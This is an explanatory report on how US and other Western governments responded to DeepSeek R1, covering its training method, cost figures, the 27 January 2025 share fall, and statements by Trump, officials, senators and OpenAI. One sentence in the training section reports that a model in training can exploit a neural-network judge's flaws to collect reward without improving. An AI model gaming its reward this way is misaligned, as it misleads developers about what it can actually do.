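# How Western governments responded to DeepSeek R1

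## DeepSeek R1 and US AI policy in January 2025

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one fragment after another. The Chinese company DeepSeek, a hedge-fund affiliate based in Hangzhou, released it on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download it for free, and DeepSeek also sold online access for a small fraction of the price of OpenAI's o1, the closest American product. The two models scored about the same on published mathematics and programming tests. A week after the release, American technology shares fell sharply, and presidents, ministers and legislators began discussing R1.

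Western governments could see R1 as evidence that a Chinese firm had caught up with the American leaders, or that capable AI had become cheaper to build and impossible to withdraw once released. Most of the response, above all in Washington, is commonly said to have focused on the first possibility and largely ignored the second. That account needs checking, because Washington had settled several of the policies later linked to R1 before the markets noticed the model, some responses did cite dangers, and some supporters of restricting chip sales to China defend the restrictions as a safety measure.

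### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, trained by DeepSeek to work through intermediate steps before it answers. When a user asks it to solve an equation, it first writes out its working at length, and may try a substitution, check it and start again before giving the result. The extra text takes more computing time but improves accuracy on hard problems. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model to the public in autumn 2024 with a preview of o1, but it hid the raw working from users. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) notes that R1 displayed its working, which was unusual at the time.

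The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training that determine its output, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token (a word or a piece of a word). DeepSeek used a design called a mixture of experts, in which much of the network consists of many small subnetworks and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. This makes the model cheaper to run.

R1 is also an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters, or "weights", run them on their own machines and modify them. DeepSeek's release notice (2025) put the model under the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence that allows commercial use. DeepSeek has not published the training data. The release cannot be undone, which is what matters most for policy. A company that sells access only through its own servers can turn a customer away, add a filter or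 withdraw the model. DeepSeek can do this on its own website, but not with copies on other people's computers. By September 2025 users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as Elizabeth Gibney reported in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

DeepSeek released six smaller models along with R1. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It took open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and trained them further on about 800,000 examples from the R1 project. The smallest run on an ordinary laptop. In its notice, DeepSeek also permitted customers to distil R1 themselves.

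Media reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had used distillation, training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later told the referees of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that its base model had taken in AI-generated text already on the web. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face and one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be fully sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek's method did not need reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

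US export controls require a licence to send listed goods, including advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, to certain countries, including China. DeepSeek says it trained R1 mainly on Nvidia's H800, a chip that the United States banned from sale to China in 2023. A Chinese company had therefore produced a model near the frontier, meaning the highest capability available at the time, while US policy was trying to limit China's supply of the necessary chips.

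### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text and described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A base model continues whatever text it receives. It has absorbed a great deal of mathematics and code but has not yet been trained to answer questions. DeepSeek's researchers then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

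Their first experiment was a model called R1-Zero, and in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical paper, they explain the procedure. For each question the model generated 16 answers. Software then marked the answers by comparing the final result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running a piece of code against test cases. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* puts it for the lay reader. (A further reward covered format: the working had to stand between set markers.) The training compares each answer with the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ out of $G$ answers, its "advantage" is

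$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and each training step makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Leaving format aside, each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, the rewards do not differ and the question contributes nothing, so the useful problems are those the model solves some of the time. Older methods of reinforcement learning usually need a second model, of similar size, to estimate how well an answer is going. Comparison within the group makes that second model unnecessary, which saves a good deal of computing.

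R1-Zero had no worked examples to imitate, but over 10,400 training steps its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer during training, with more passages that check or revise earlier steps. The method depends on problems with checkable answers. For reasoning tasks, the researchers avoided using another neural network as judge because they had found that a model in training can exploit the judge's flaws to collect reward without getting better at the task.

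R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek therefore first trained a model on a few thousand readable worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 new reasoning samples, keeping only correct ones. It then added some 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained V3-Base on the combined set. A final round of reinforcement learning used two more models to score answers for helpfulness and safety.

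DeepSeek published this method together with the weights. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 up to September. A government that wanted to slow the spread of R1's capabilities would therefore have had to address the published method as well as the product, and neither banning an app nor limiting chip sales removes a method from circulation.

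### R1 and o1 compared

The table compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. The scores come from the paper *DeepSeek-R1*. R1's prices come from DeepSeek's notice, and o1's come from VentureBeat's report on the release.

| | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition-level mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
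| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.55 | $15 |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $60 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, trailed it somewhat in science and code editing, and did much worse on factual questions. DeepSeek's researchers copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult, so small differences between the two models' scores mean little. They also concede that the training data may include paraphrased questions from tests published before 2024. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, provided a more independent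 check. On 24 January, R1 tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in the site's ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

R1 and o1 differed much more in price than in scores. Per token, o1 cost about 27 times as much as R1. The ratio for a finished task may differ, since reasoning models vary in how many tokens they use to answer. A low price also does not prove a low cost, because a company can sell at a loss. But R1's weights were open, so other firms could rent chips and serve the model themselves. As Taboga observes, the cost of renting the chips therefore limited the price of using R1, and no single vendor could set it.

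### What the cost figures include

DeepSeek has published two figures for the cost of training, nine months apart, and they measure different things.

The larger and older figure, $5.576 million, is for V3 and was published in December 2024, before R1 was released. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, of which 2.664 million went to the main training run on a cluster of 2,048 chips, and multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explicitly warns that the sum covers only the model's official training and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the figure prices only chip time, it also leaves out salaries and what DeepSeek paid for its hardware.

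The smaller figure, about $294,000, is for R1. It first became public on 17 September 2025, when Nature published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). People often describe it as the cost of R1's reinforcement learning, which is nearly right. It consists of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the data for the supervised stages, and $82,000 for R1 itself, again at $2 per chip-hour. It leaves out the cost of V3, the model from which R1 was trained. Since the calculation includes only H800 hours, it also seems to leave out the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on another Nvidia chip, the A100.

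Together the two figures come to about $5.87 million. Taboga compares them with estimates in Stanford University's AI Index of the computing cost of other models: $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Analysts soon disputed how much DeepSeek had spent. The $294,000 figure cannot have influenced anyone in January 2025, because the figure in circulation then was V3's, which covered the final training run of a model that had been public for a month.

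### US policy before the market fall

R1 appeared on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, in the middle of a busy two weeks for American AI policy.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January | The outgoing Biden administration announces the AI diffusion rule on exports of advanced chips |
| 14 January | President Biden signs an order to open federal land to AI data centres |
| 20 January | President Trump revokes Biden's 2023 order on AI safety; DeepSeek releases R1 |
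| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce the Stargate data-centre venture at the White House |
| 23 January | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 |
| 27 January | Technology shares fall |

The diffusion rule, which officials had finished a week before R1 came out, divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced American chips with few limits, some 150 countries in a middle group faced caps, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not those of open-weight models.

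Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office, along with dozens of other orders. The Republican party platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, so the decision was at least six months old when DeepSeek released R1.

Stargate was a private venture backed by the president. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Construction had already begun on the first site, in Texas.

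Of the US measures that month, Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", is the hardest to rule out as a response to R1, because Trump signed it three days after the release. It declared a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", directed agencies to identify actions taken under Biden's AI order that conflicted with this policy and to suspend, revise or rescind them, and gave presidential advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. The text mentions neither DeepSeek nor China. The order completed Trump's 20 January revocation of Biden's order, and it preceded the alarm over R1. Taboga dates the main movement in share prices to 24–27 January, after the first adoption figures and outside analyses of the model had circulated. Someone in the White House may have read about R1 by the 23rd, but the order's direction was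 already fixed.

None of these measures can count as a response to the R1 shock. The United States had dropped its main federal safety requirement for AI developers and committed itself to an action plan aimed at dominance before R1 affected share prices. This makes R1's influence harder to prove. Evidence that R1 made American policy less cautious would have to show a change from this course after 27 January. The existence of an action plan in the summer of 2025 is not enough, because the government had already committed to producing one.

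### Competition shock and risk signal

A government can read a new model as a competition shock, a sign that a rival has caught up, which calls for faster development at home or obstacles to rivals abroad. It can also read the model as a risk signal, a sign that AI has become more dangerous, which calls for caution from all developers, whatever their nationality. The same facts can support both readings. If R1 was cheap to train, the American lead was shorter than people had assumed, and many more groups could now afford to build something similar. Open weights may make Chinese technology the standard on which the world builds, and they also let anyone strip out the safeguards.

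Some early American policy commentary treated R1 mainly as a matter of competition with China. In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Yasir Atalan denied that R1 was a "Sputnik moment", a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957, but warned that the next Chinese breakthrough could become one. He recommended investment in infrastructure, support for open-source AI and better-targeted export controls. He also called for programmes to evaluate new models for bias. The executive summary of the University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), published a month after R1, groups its lessons under export controls, innovation policy and the trajectory of the industry, with no separate heading for safety.

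There was also evidence for seeing R1 as a risk, some of it from DeepSeek. In its ethics section, the later version of *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that users can trick the model into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that its stronger reasoning makes such plans more workable. It adds that further training of a public model can undo its protections. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would have the same weaknesses, because they don't depend on where the developer is.

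Governments seldom say which of the two readings a policy reflects, and a single official can hold both. To sort the policies, it helps to ask which danger the government named, whom its response constrains, and whether that response was already under way.

The question about danger has more than two possible answers. A government may object to R1 because user data goes to China, for instance, but that complaint is about one company's service and would lapse if the same model ran on a European server. Asking whom a measure constrains helps distinguish policy from rhetoric, since a minister can warn of catastrophic risk and then restrict only foreigners. The test is whether the response tightens or loosens the constraints on the government's own AI developers. A government that takes R1 seriously as a sign of risk should tighten them, whereas one that sees it as a competition shock tends to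 leave them alone or loosen them. The question about timing excludes measures that would have come anyway, but it needs some care because an event can speed up or harden a policy that it did not start.

The dangers named in Executive Order 14179 are barriers to American innovation and ideological bias in AI systems. The order binds federal agencies and loosens constraints on American developers, as we would expect after a competition shock. But it was already under way, so it is evidence of the administration's prior course, not of R1's effect.

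## The stock market fall of 27 January 2025

R1 became financial news a week after its release. On Monday 27 January 2025, investors sold technology shares in Asia, then in Europe and then in New York. Nvidia, the main supplier of the chips that train and run AI models, lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. President Trump commented on DeepSeek the same day, so the model entered American political debate along with the news of the losses.

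### Why prices moved a week late

Little of the technical information was new by then. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost in December, and R1's weights, prices and test scores on 20 January, when US exchanges were closed. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, the Banca d'Italia, dates the main price movement to 24–27 January, when public attention also surged. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, reports that DeepSeek's phone app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on Sunday 26 January, and that American Google searches for the company peaked on the 28th. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of a social network, also puts the peak of public attention a week after the release, but bases that date on app rankings, share prices and press coverage rather than on its own data. App rankings, share prices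 and press coverage all moved within a few days of one another, so it is hard to say which of them set off the others.

Oddly, V3's cost figure did not move Nvidia's shares in December. Perhaps investors thought the cost mattered only once a cheap model had matched o1, or perhaps few of them had read a technical report from a little-known company.

Nvidia's share price depended on forecasts of how many chips the large technology companies would buy. Javier Correonero, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble on China’s DeepSeek AI Advances*, said the case for investing in AI suppliers had until then rested on the belief that more spending led to better models. If DeepSeek had reached the frontier with a small fraction of the spending, the forecasts were too high. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at a wealth-management firm, said in TRT World's *Trump positive about DeepSeek* that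 this could mean less demand for chips, new power generation and large data centres. Robert Trager of Oxford University gave a slightly different explanation in Meyer (2025), *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*. In his view, investors thought that a fast follower could capture much of the gain from AI, so paying perhaps ten times as much to stay at the frontier was a poor investment, even if chips remained useful.

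### Which shares fell

The table gives Taboga's figures for 24–27 January.

| Share or index | Change |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| Datastream world semiconductor index | −12.0% |
| SOX (US-listed semiconductor companies) | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% |

Companies that supply data centres lost the most. Broadcom and Marvell, two other chip designers, fell 17.4 and 19.1 percent. The power company Vistra was down more than 25 percent during the morning, and Morningstar's *AI stock rout* put the day's fall in US utilities at 3.6 percent. Apple rose 3.3 percent, and health care and consumer staples held up well, according to CME Group's summary. Meta buys Nvidia's chips in bulk and gives its own models away, so cheaper AI could save it money without undercutting a product.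 Microsoft and Alphabet, which also fell, are large buyers too, but both had an interest in selling access to expensive closed models.

This pattern is better explained by investors lowering their forecasts of chip demand than by general alarm about AI or China. If that explanation is right, Nvidia's shares should have fallen in much the same way if an American company had made the same claim about costs. Taboga finds a smaller fall in chip shares after the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came with no comparable claim of low cost.

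Carew, Cooper and Banerjee put Nvidia's loss at $593 billion in a Reuters report, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, while The Edge Singapore carried a Bloomberg figure of $589 billion. Both figures are more than double the previous record loss of about $279 billion, which Nvidia set in September 2024. The new record owed much to Nvidia's size, since the company was worth about $3.5 trillion before its shares fell 17 percent. The percentage fall was Nvidia's largest since March 2020. The $1 trillion loss reported in headlines was the combined loss of chip, power and infrastructure companies with a stake in AI, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025). Technology shares recovered part of their losses later that week.

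### What the event studies can show

An event window is the set of days over which a researcher measures the price change that accompanied a piece of news. A wider window can catch late reactions but also takes in other news. Taboga compares the closing prices on the first and last days of the window. His window for R1 runs from Friday 24 January to Monday 27 January, so his figures cover a single trading session.

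He declines to call them effects of R1. He picked the window from market commentary, so its edges are somewhat arbitrary, and it fell in earnings season, when companies publish results that move their shares for other reasons. Such news could have added to the fall or hidden part of it, and he therefore does not treat the figures even as upper limits on R1's effect. He also reports raw price changes, whereas most event studies first subtract the return that the share would probably have earned anyway:

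$$AR_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - \hat{R}_{i,t}, \qquad CAR_i = \sum_{t} AR_{i,t}$$

Here $R_{i,t}$ is the actual return of share $i$ on day $t$, $\hat{R}_{i,t}$ is the return that a statistical model predicts, and $AR_{i,t}$ is the abnormal return. The cumulative abnormal return, $CAR_i$, is the sum of $AR_{i,t}$ over the window.

His caution is right for the exact percentages, but it is less of a reason to doubt that DeepSeek caused most of Nvidia's fall. Reuters and Bloomberg both blamed DeepSeek that day, and the losses followed the chip supply chain. Company results that could take 17 percent off Nvidia in one session would have been reported as news in their own right.

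Zhao makes the adjustment for the six trading days from 21 to 28 January, predicting each share's return from three factors: the market as a whole, the gap between small and large companies, and the gap between shares that are cheap and expensive relative to the company's book value. She sorts American companies by how often their earnings calls in 2023 and 2024 mentioned generative AI, and leaves AI developers and their hardware suppliers out of the main sample. Companies that mentioned it often gained about 1.2 percent relative to the rest, or roughly $200 billion across 733 firms, and the gain did not reverse over the following month. AI developers and hardware suppliers returned an average of 4.6 percentage points less than predicted. So investors seem to have expected cheap open models to help companies that use AI and hurt those that supply it.

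Her draft is marked preliminary, and the longer window includes the Stargate announcement on 21 January, which promised large purchases of chips, and Trump's threat on the 27th to put tariffs on chips from Taiwan. She reran the test with mentions of tariffs in place of mentions of AI and found no significant effect, which makes it less likely that the tariff threat explains the result for AI users. The figure for suppliers is harder to separate from the effects of this other news.

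*Silicon Disruption* (2025) also finds a significant negative reaction in US semiconductor shares. Not every study uses the same event date, however. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which compares 29 releases of leading models, lists 27 January as the date on which the market recognised R1 but anchors its analysis on the release date, 20 January. This treats all the releases alike, but a window of two or three days from the 20th would end before the fall. Trump's inauguration was also on 20 January, as Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues (2026) point out in a study of Nasdaq 100 technology companies, and a new president gives investors other reasons to trade.

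### The dispute over DeepSeek's costs

The investors based their inference on DeepSeek's account of its own spending, but neither of the company's published cost figures gives a total. In Fortune the day after the fall, Meyer gave V3's figure of under $6 million as the cost of R1, though he noted that it excluded earlier research.

Outside estimates of DeepSeek's hardware were far higher than the 2,048 chips on which the company says it trained V3. Gazeta's *DeepSeek*, an article in a Brazilian newspaper, cited an estimate that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, had stockpiled about 50,000 Nvidia A100s, an older chip that the United States no longer allowed to be sold to China. Others suspected that the company had large numbers of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Taboga notes that DeepSeek's efficiency claims were mostly self-reported and that later analyses, including one by the research firm SemiAnalysis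 on 31 January, raised doubts about them.

A company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing in a year and truthfully report that one training run cost under $6 million. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, running 50,000 chips for a year would cost about $876 million. A100s should rent for less, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek had that many or kept them in use.

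In *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025), a collection of comments from Council on Foreign Relations fellows, Rush Doshi describes two camps. The "downplayers" thought DeepSeek had relied on a covert supply of advanced chips. The "hypers" thought it had obtained chips despite the controls or learned to do without them, and probably both. If the downplayers were right, R1 was weak evidence for lower chip demand, because DeepSeek would itself have been a heavy user of advanced chips.

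But DeepSeek's total spending is a poor measure of how easily capable AI could spread. A second developer could start from the published method without paying again for all of DeepSeek's failed experiments. Anyone who only wanted to use or modify R1 could download it for free, and other companies that served it could measure its running costs themselves. The doubts about DeepSeek's accounts therefore weakened the case for selling Nvidia shares much more than the case for treating R1 as a sign of risk.

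### Chip demand after R1

Some on Wall Street thought the sell-off had gone too far, Confino (2025) reported on 28 January in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*. On Friday 24 January, after R1's release, Meta had said it might spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. In *Tech stocks slide on DeepSeek concerns*, UBS said this was almost $10 billion more than the market had expected and took it as a sign that the large companies' spending plans were intact.

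Nvidia's sales have risen sharply since then, contrary to what the pessimists expected. Its revenue was $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. For the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported $115.8 billion, about twice the figure of a year earlier, with $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Operators of the largest data centres accounted for $60.1 billion, up 71 percent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Chips are only part of these operators' capital spending, but they are the part that investors had expected R1 to reduce.

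The usual explanation is the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Suppose each task needs an amount of computing $c$, and users ask for $Q$ tasks, so that total computing is $cQ$. If the price of a task falls in line with $c$, and use responds to price with a constant elasticity $\varepsilon$, then

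$$Q \propto c^{-\varepsilon} \quad \text{and} \quad cQ \propto c^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

When each task needs less computing, total computing rises only if the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1. A tenfold cut in computing per task roughly triples the total if the elasticity is 1.5, and reduces it by about two thirds if the elasticity is 0.5. The investors who sold Nvidia were in effect betting on an elasticity below 1, at least for the next few years.

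Taboga reports usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many different models. Its traffic grew from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Over the same period, the share going to the closed models of four large American developers fell from 64 to 23 percent. Use of those models still grew nearly fortyfold, so cheap open models evidently did not stop people from buying expensive closed ones.

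Taboga calls the result the Jevons paradox in practice, which may be a slight overstatement. OpenRouter is one marketplace, and some of its growth must reflect new customers finding the site. He also names a second cause, the shift to reasoning models and to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps. These use more tokens per task, so $c$ was rising for some kinds of work while the price of each token fell. Chip demand could have grown for that reason even if usage responded only modestly to lower prices. The figures refute the prediction that demand would shrink, but we can't determine from them how much of the growth came from cheaper AI, let alone from R1.

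### What share prices left out

A share price responds to news that changes the profits investors expect a company to make. If someone strips the safeguards from a copy of R1 and uses it for fraud, the victims are harmed, but Nvidia does not pay for the damage. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. No share or bond traded on 27 January would have paid out specifically because dangerous capabilities had become easier to obtain. Shares in cybersecurity companies come closest, but their prices depend on what customers will pay for protection rather than on the harm itself.

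A broad index could in principle fall on news of a dangerous model, because a large enough disaster would damage most companies. But the effect of a small change in the odds of such a disaster would be too small to detect beside a 17 percent fall in one of the index's biggest members, and the sectors furthest from AI did comparatively well that day. TRT World describes investors moving into government bonds, yen and Swiss francs, but as a retreat from falling shares. The trades don't show whether investors had considered the dangers of R1 or how large they thought those dangers were.

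Share prices do fall when limits on AI threaten sales. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell 9.3 percent and the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent on 5 November 2026, after voters in the US midterm elections had backed limits on data centres. A politician who judged AI policy by the stock market would quickly see the losses from restraint but not the benefits.

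Much of the coverage in January 2025 discussed R1 in terms of the market losses. Fortune had published McKenna (2025), *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, by late Monday morning. TRT World included Trump's remarks in a report on the sell-off, and in them he treated R1 as a cheaper method that American companies could copy. Meyer wrote that the administration, like investors, appeared to have been caught unawares, and asked experts how Trump would help American technology companies hit back. Froman asked his colleagues why the reaction had been so strong and what R1 meant for competition between the United States and China. Six fellows answered, on subjects from efficient training to export controls, and none mentioned misuse of the model.

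The app's popularity and the company's nationality would have attracted attention even without the market fall, and the Trump administration had made its views on AI regulation plain a week earlier, so it would be too strong to say that the fall caused politicians to ignore safety. But the sell-off produced a record figure within hours, on a day when nobody had a comparable figure for how much R1 added to the risk of misuse. The press still compares later losses with that day's, as *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock* (Sen, 2026) did with those of November 2026.

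## From Trump's "wake-up call" to the AI Action Plan

Trump spoke about DeepSeek on the evening of 27 January 2025, at a dinner for House Republicans at his golf resort in Miami. The official transcript appears in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents as *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025). It is 20 pages long and mostly about immigration, tariffs and taxes, with less than half a page on AI.

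Trump told the audience that he had revoked Biden's "destructive" AI regulations the week before. He said he had recently been reading about a Chinese company with a faster and much cheaper way of making AI. Nobody really knew if the claim was true, he added, but if it was, he viewed it as "a positive", because American companies would do the same and get the same result for less money. He said the release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", which had to be "laser-focused on competing to win", and promised to unleash America's technology companies.

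Trump's welcome and his warning both concerned American business. He liked the method because it would cut costs, and he was surprised that it came from China because, he said, "we're always first". He didn't mention any harm that people could do with R1. These remarks took only a minute or two of a long, partly improvised speech, so they are weak evidence of what his government thought, but his officials had more time to prepare and gave much the same account over the next two days.

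### Officials and legislators

David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, quickly wrote on X that R1 showed the AI race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order (Fox Business, *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*). The order, he wrote, had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. Much of that regulation concerns political content, so it is not closely comparable to Biden's order. But the order's main requirement for leading developers was to report their safety tests, and it is hard to see how that could explain why o1 cost 27 times as much as R1.

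The next day, Sacks said in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* that the United States was three to six months ahead of China, since R1 was comparable to o1, which had come out about four months earlier. He also thought it possible that DeepSeek had taken American intellectual property, according to OODA Loop's *White House evaluates effect of China AI app DeepSeek on national security*.

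Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, came closest to treating R1 as a security matter. At her first briefing, on 28 January, she said that the National Security Council was "looking into" the implications. Reuters reported that she did not indicate what the review would cover or whether any action would follow, and Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) said it was unclear what the implications might be. Leavitt was more specific about the remedy, saying that Trump had signed orders to roll back regulation of the AI industry because he believed in restoring American dominance, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese 'DeepSeek A Wake-Up Call For US AI'*. She also accused the Biden administration of having "sat on its hands" while China caught up, although Axios noted that Biden had repeatedly restricted China's access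 to advanced chips.

Speaker Mike Johnson sounded more alarmed than the president at the same Republican retreat. NTD's *Trump Says China's DeepSeek a 'Wake-Up Call' for US Tech Companies* (2025) reports that he accused China of stealing intellectual property and trying to get "a leg up on us on AI". He called this a serious threat to the economy and to security "in every way", but did not say what the model itself might do.

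Leading Democrats described the problem in similar terms. On the Senate floor on 27 January, their leader, Chuck Schumer, warned that "if Congress does not lead the way, we are going to fall behind", according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, his office's summary of a second speech, presents DeepSeek as a reason to keep the country's technological lead over China. Schumer was also familiar with concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. In 2023 he had convened a series of private forums for senators, one of which had "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" in its title.

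Other legislators, from both parties, focused on chips and the danger of China obtaining American technology. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Josh Hawley told Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, that DeepSeek was "an export control failure". John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), asked the national security adviser on 30 January to consider new controls on the chips DeepSeek relied on.

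### Lutnick's confirmation hearing

The Senate Commerce Committee questioned Lutnick on 29 January. The Commerce Department, which he was about to lead, ran the export controls and housed the AI Safety Institute, the government's small testing body for advanced models, so the hearing covered both subjects.

At Howard Lutnick's confirmation hearing, Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, said that the United States was in a dead heat with China on AI and asked about threats from the Chinese Communist Party. Lutnick answered that DeepSeek had relied on Meta's open platform and Nvidia chips, and that China should "stop using our tools to compete with us", according to Rev's transcript, *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*. Nextgov's *Trump's Commerce pick backs light-touch regulation in emerging tech policy* (2025) reported that he told the committee DeepSeek had not been "done all above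 board". He also promised to be rigorous about restrictions. The accusation of theft went further than the public evidence. DeepSeek had built some of its smaller models on Meta's Llama, but Meta gives Llama's weights away.

Senator John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, called DeepSeek's model "TikTok on steroids", comparing it to the Chinese-owned video app that Congress had voted to ban unless its owner sold it. Curtis worried about the Chinese Communist Party's influence over Americans. Lutnick answered by talking about reciprocity in trade.

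Several senators raised the safety of AI in general. John Thune, the Republican leader, wanted "basic accountability for high risk AI models" without onerous rules, and complained that the Biden administration had seen AI only as a threat. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked what would replace Biden's policy on the AI Safety Institute, which he called one of the few parts of AI policy nobody was fighting over. Curtis offered to help give the institute "new life or new legs". Lutnick told Schatz that the department should set AI standards with a light touch, as it did for cybersecurity. In June 2025 he took "safety" out of the institute's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but kept its testers.

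These exchanges show that members of both parties knew about high-risk models and supported a body to test them, so a lack of awareness doesn't explain the silence about R1's risks. Curtis moved from DeepSeek to the institute within a couple of minutes, but he presented DeepSeek as a problem of Chinese influence and the institute as a separate matter. None of these senators suggested that the institute test R1, perhaps partly because independent tests of the model's safeguards were only beginning to appear that week.

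### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

Executive Order 14179 had already called for an AI action plan. On 6 February the White House science office invited public suggestions for the plan, due by 15 March, and it received more than 10,000 comments. The office asked for ways to sustain American dominance and to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. Its long list of possible topics also included risks, safety standards and cybersecurity. Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* (2025) reported the day after the request that officials were dropping Biden-era protections, such as those against biased algorithms, and that critics feared AI would spread unchecked.

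In OpenAI's submission, a letter of 13 March, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, cites DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead is narrow and shrinking. He calls the company "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and compares it to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer that the United States had spent years trying to keep out of Western networks. He argues that building critical infrastructure on DeepSeek's models is a serious risk because Chinese law can oblige the company to alter the models or hand over data. Any company based in China faces similar legal pressure, so this argument supports general caution about Chinese suppliers better than it supports the claim of state control.

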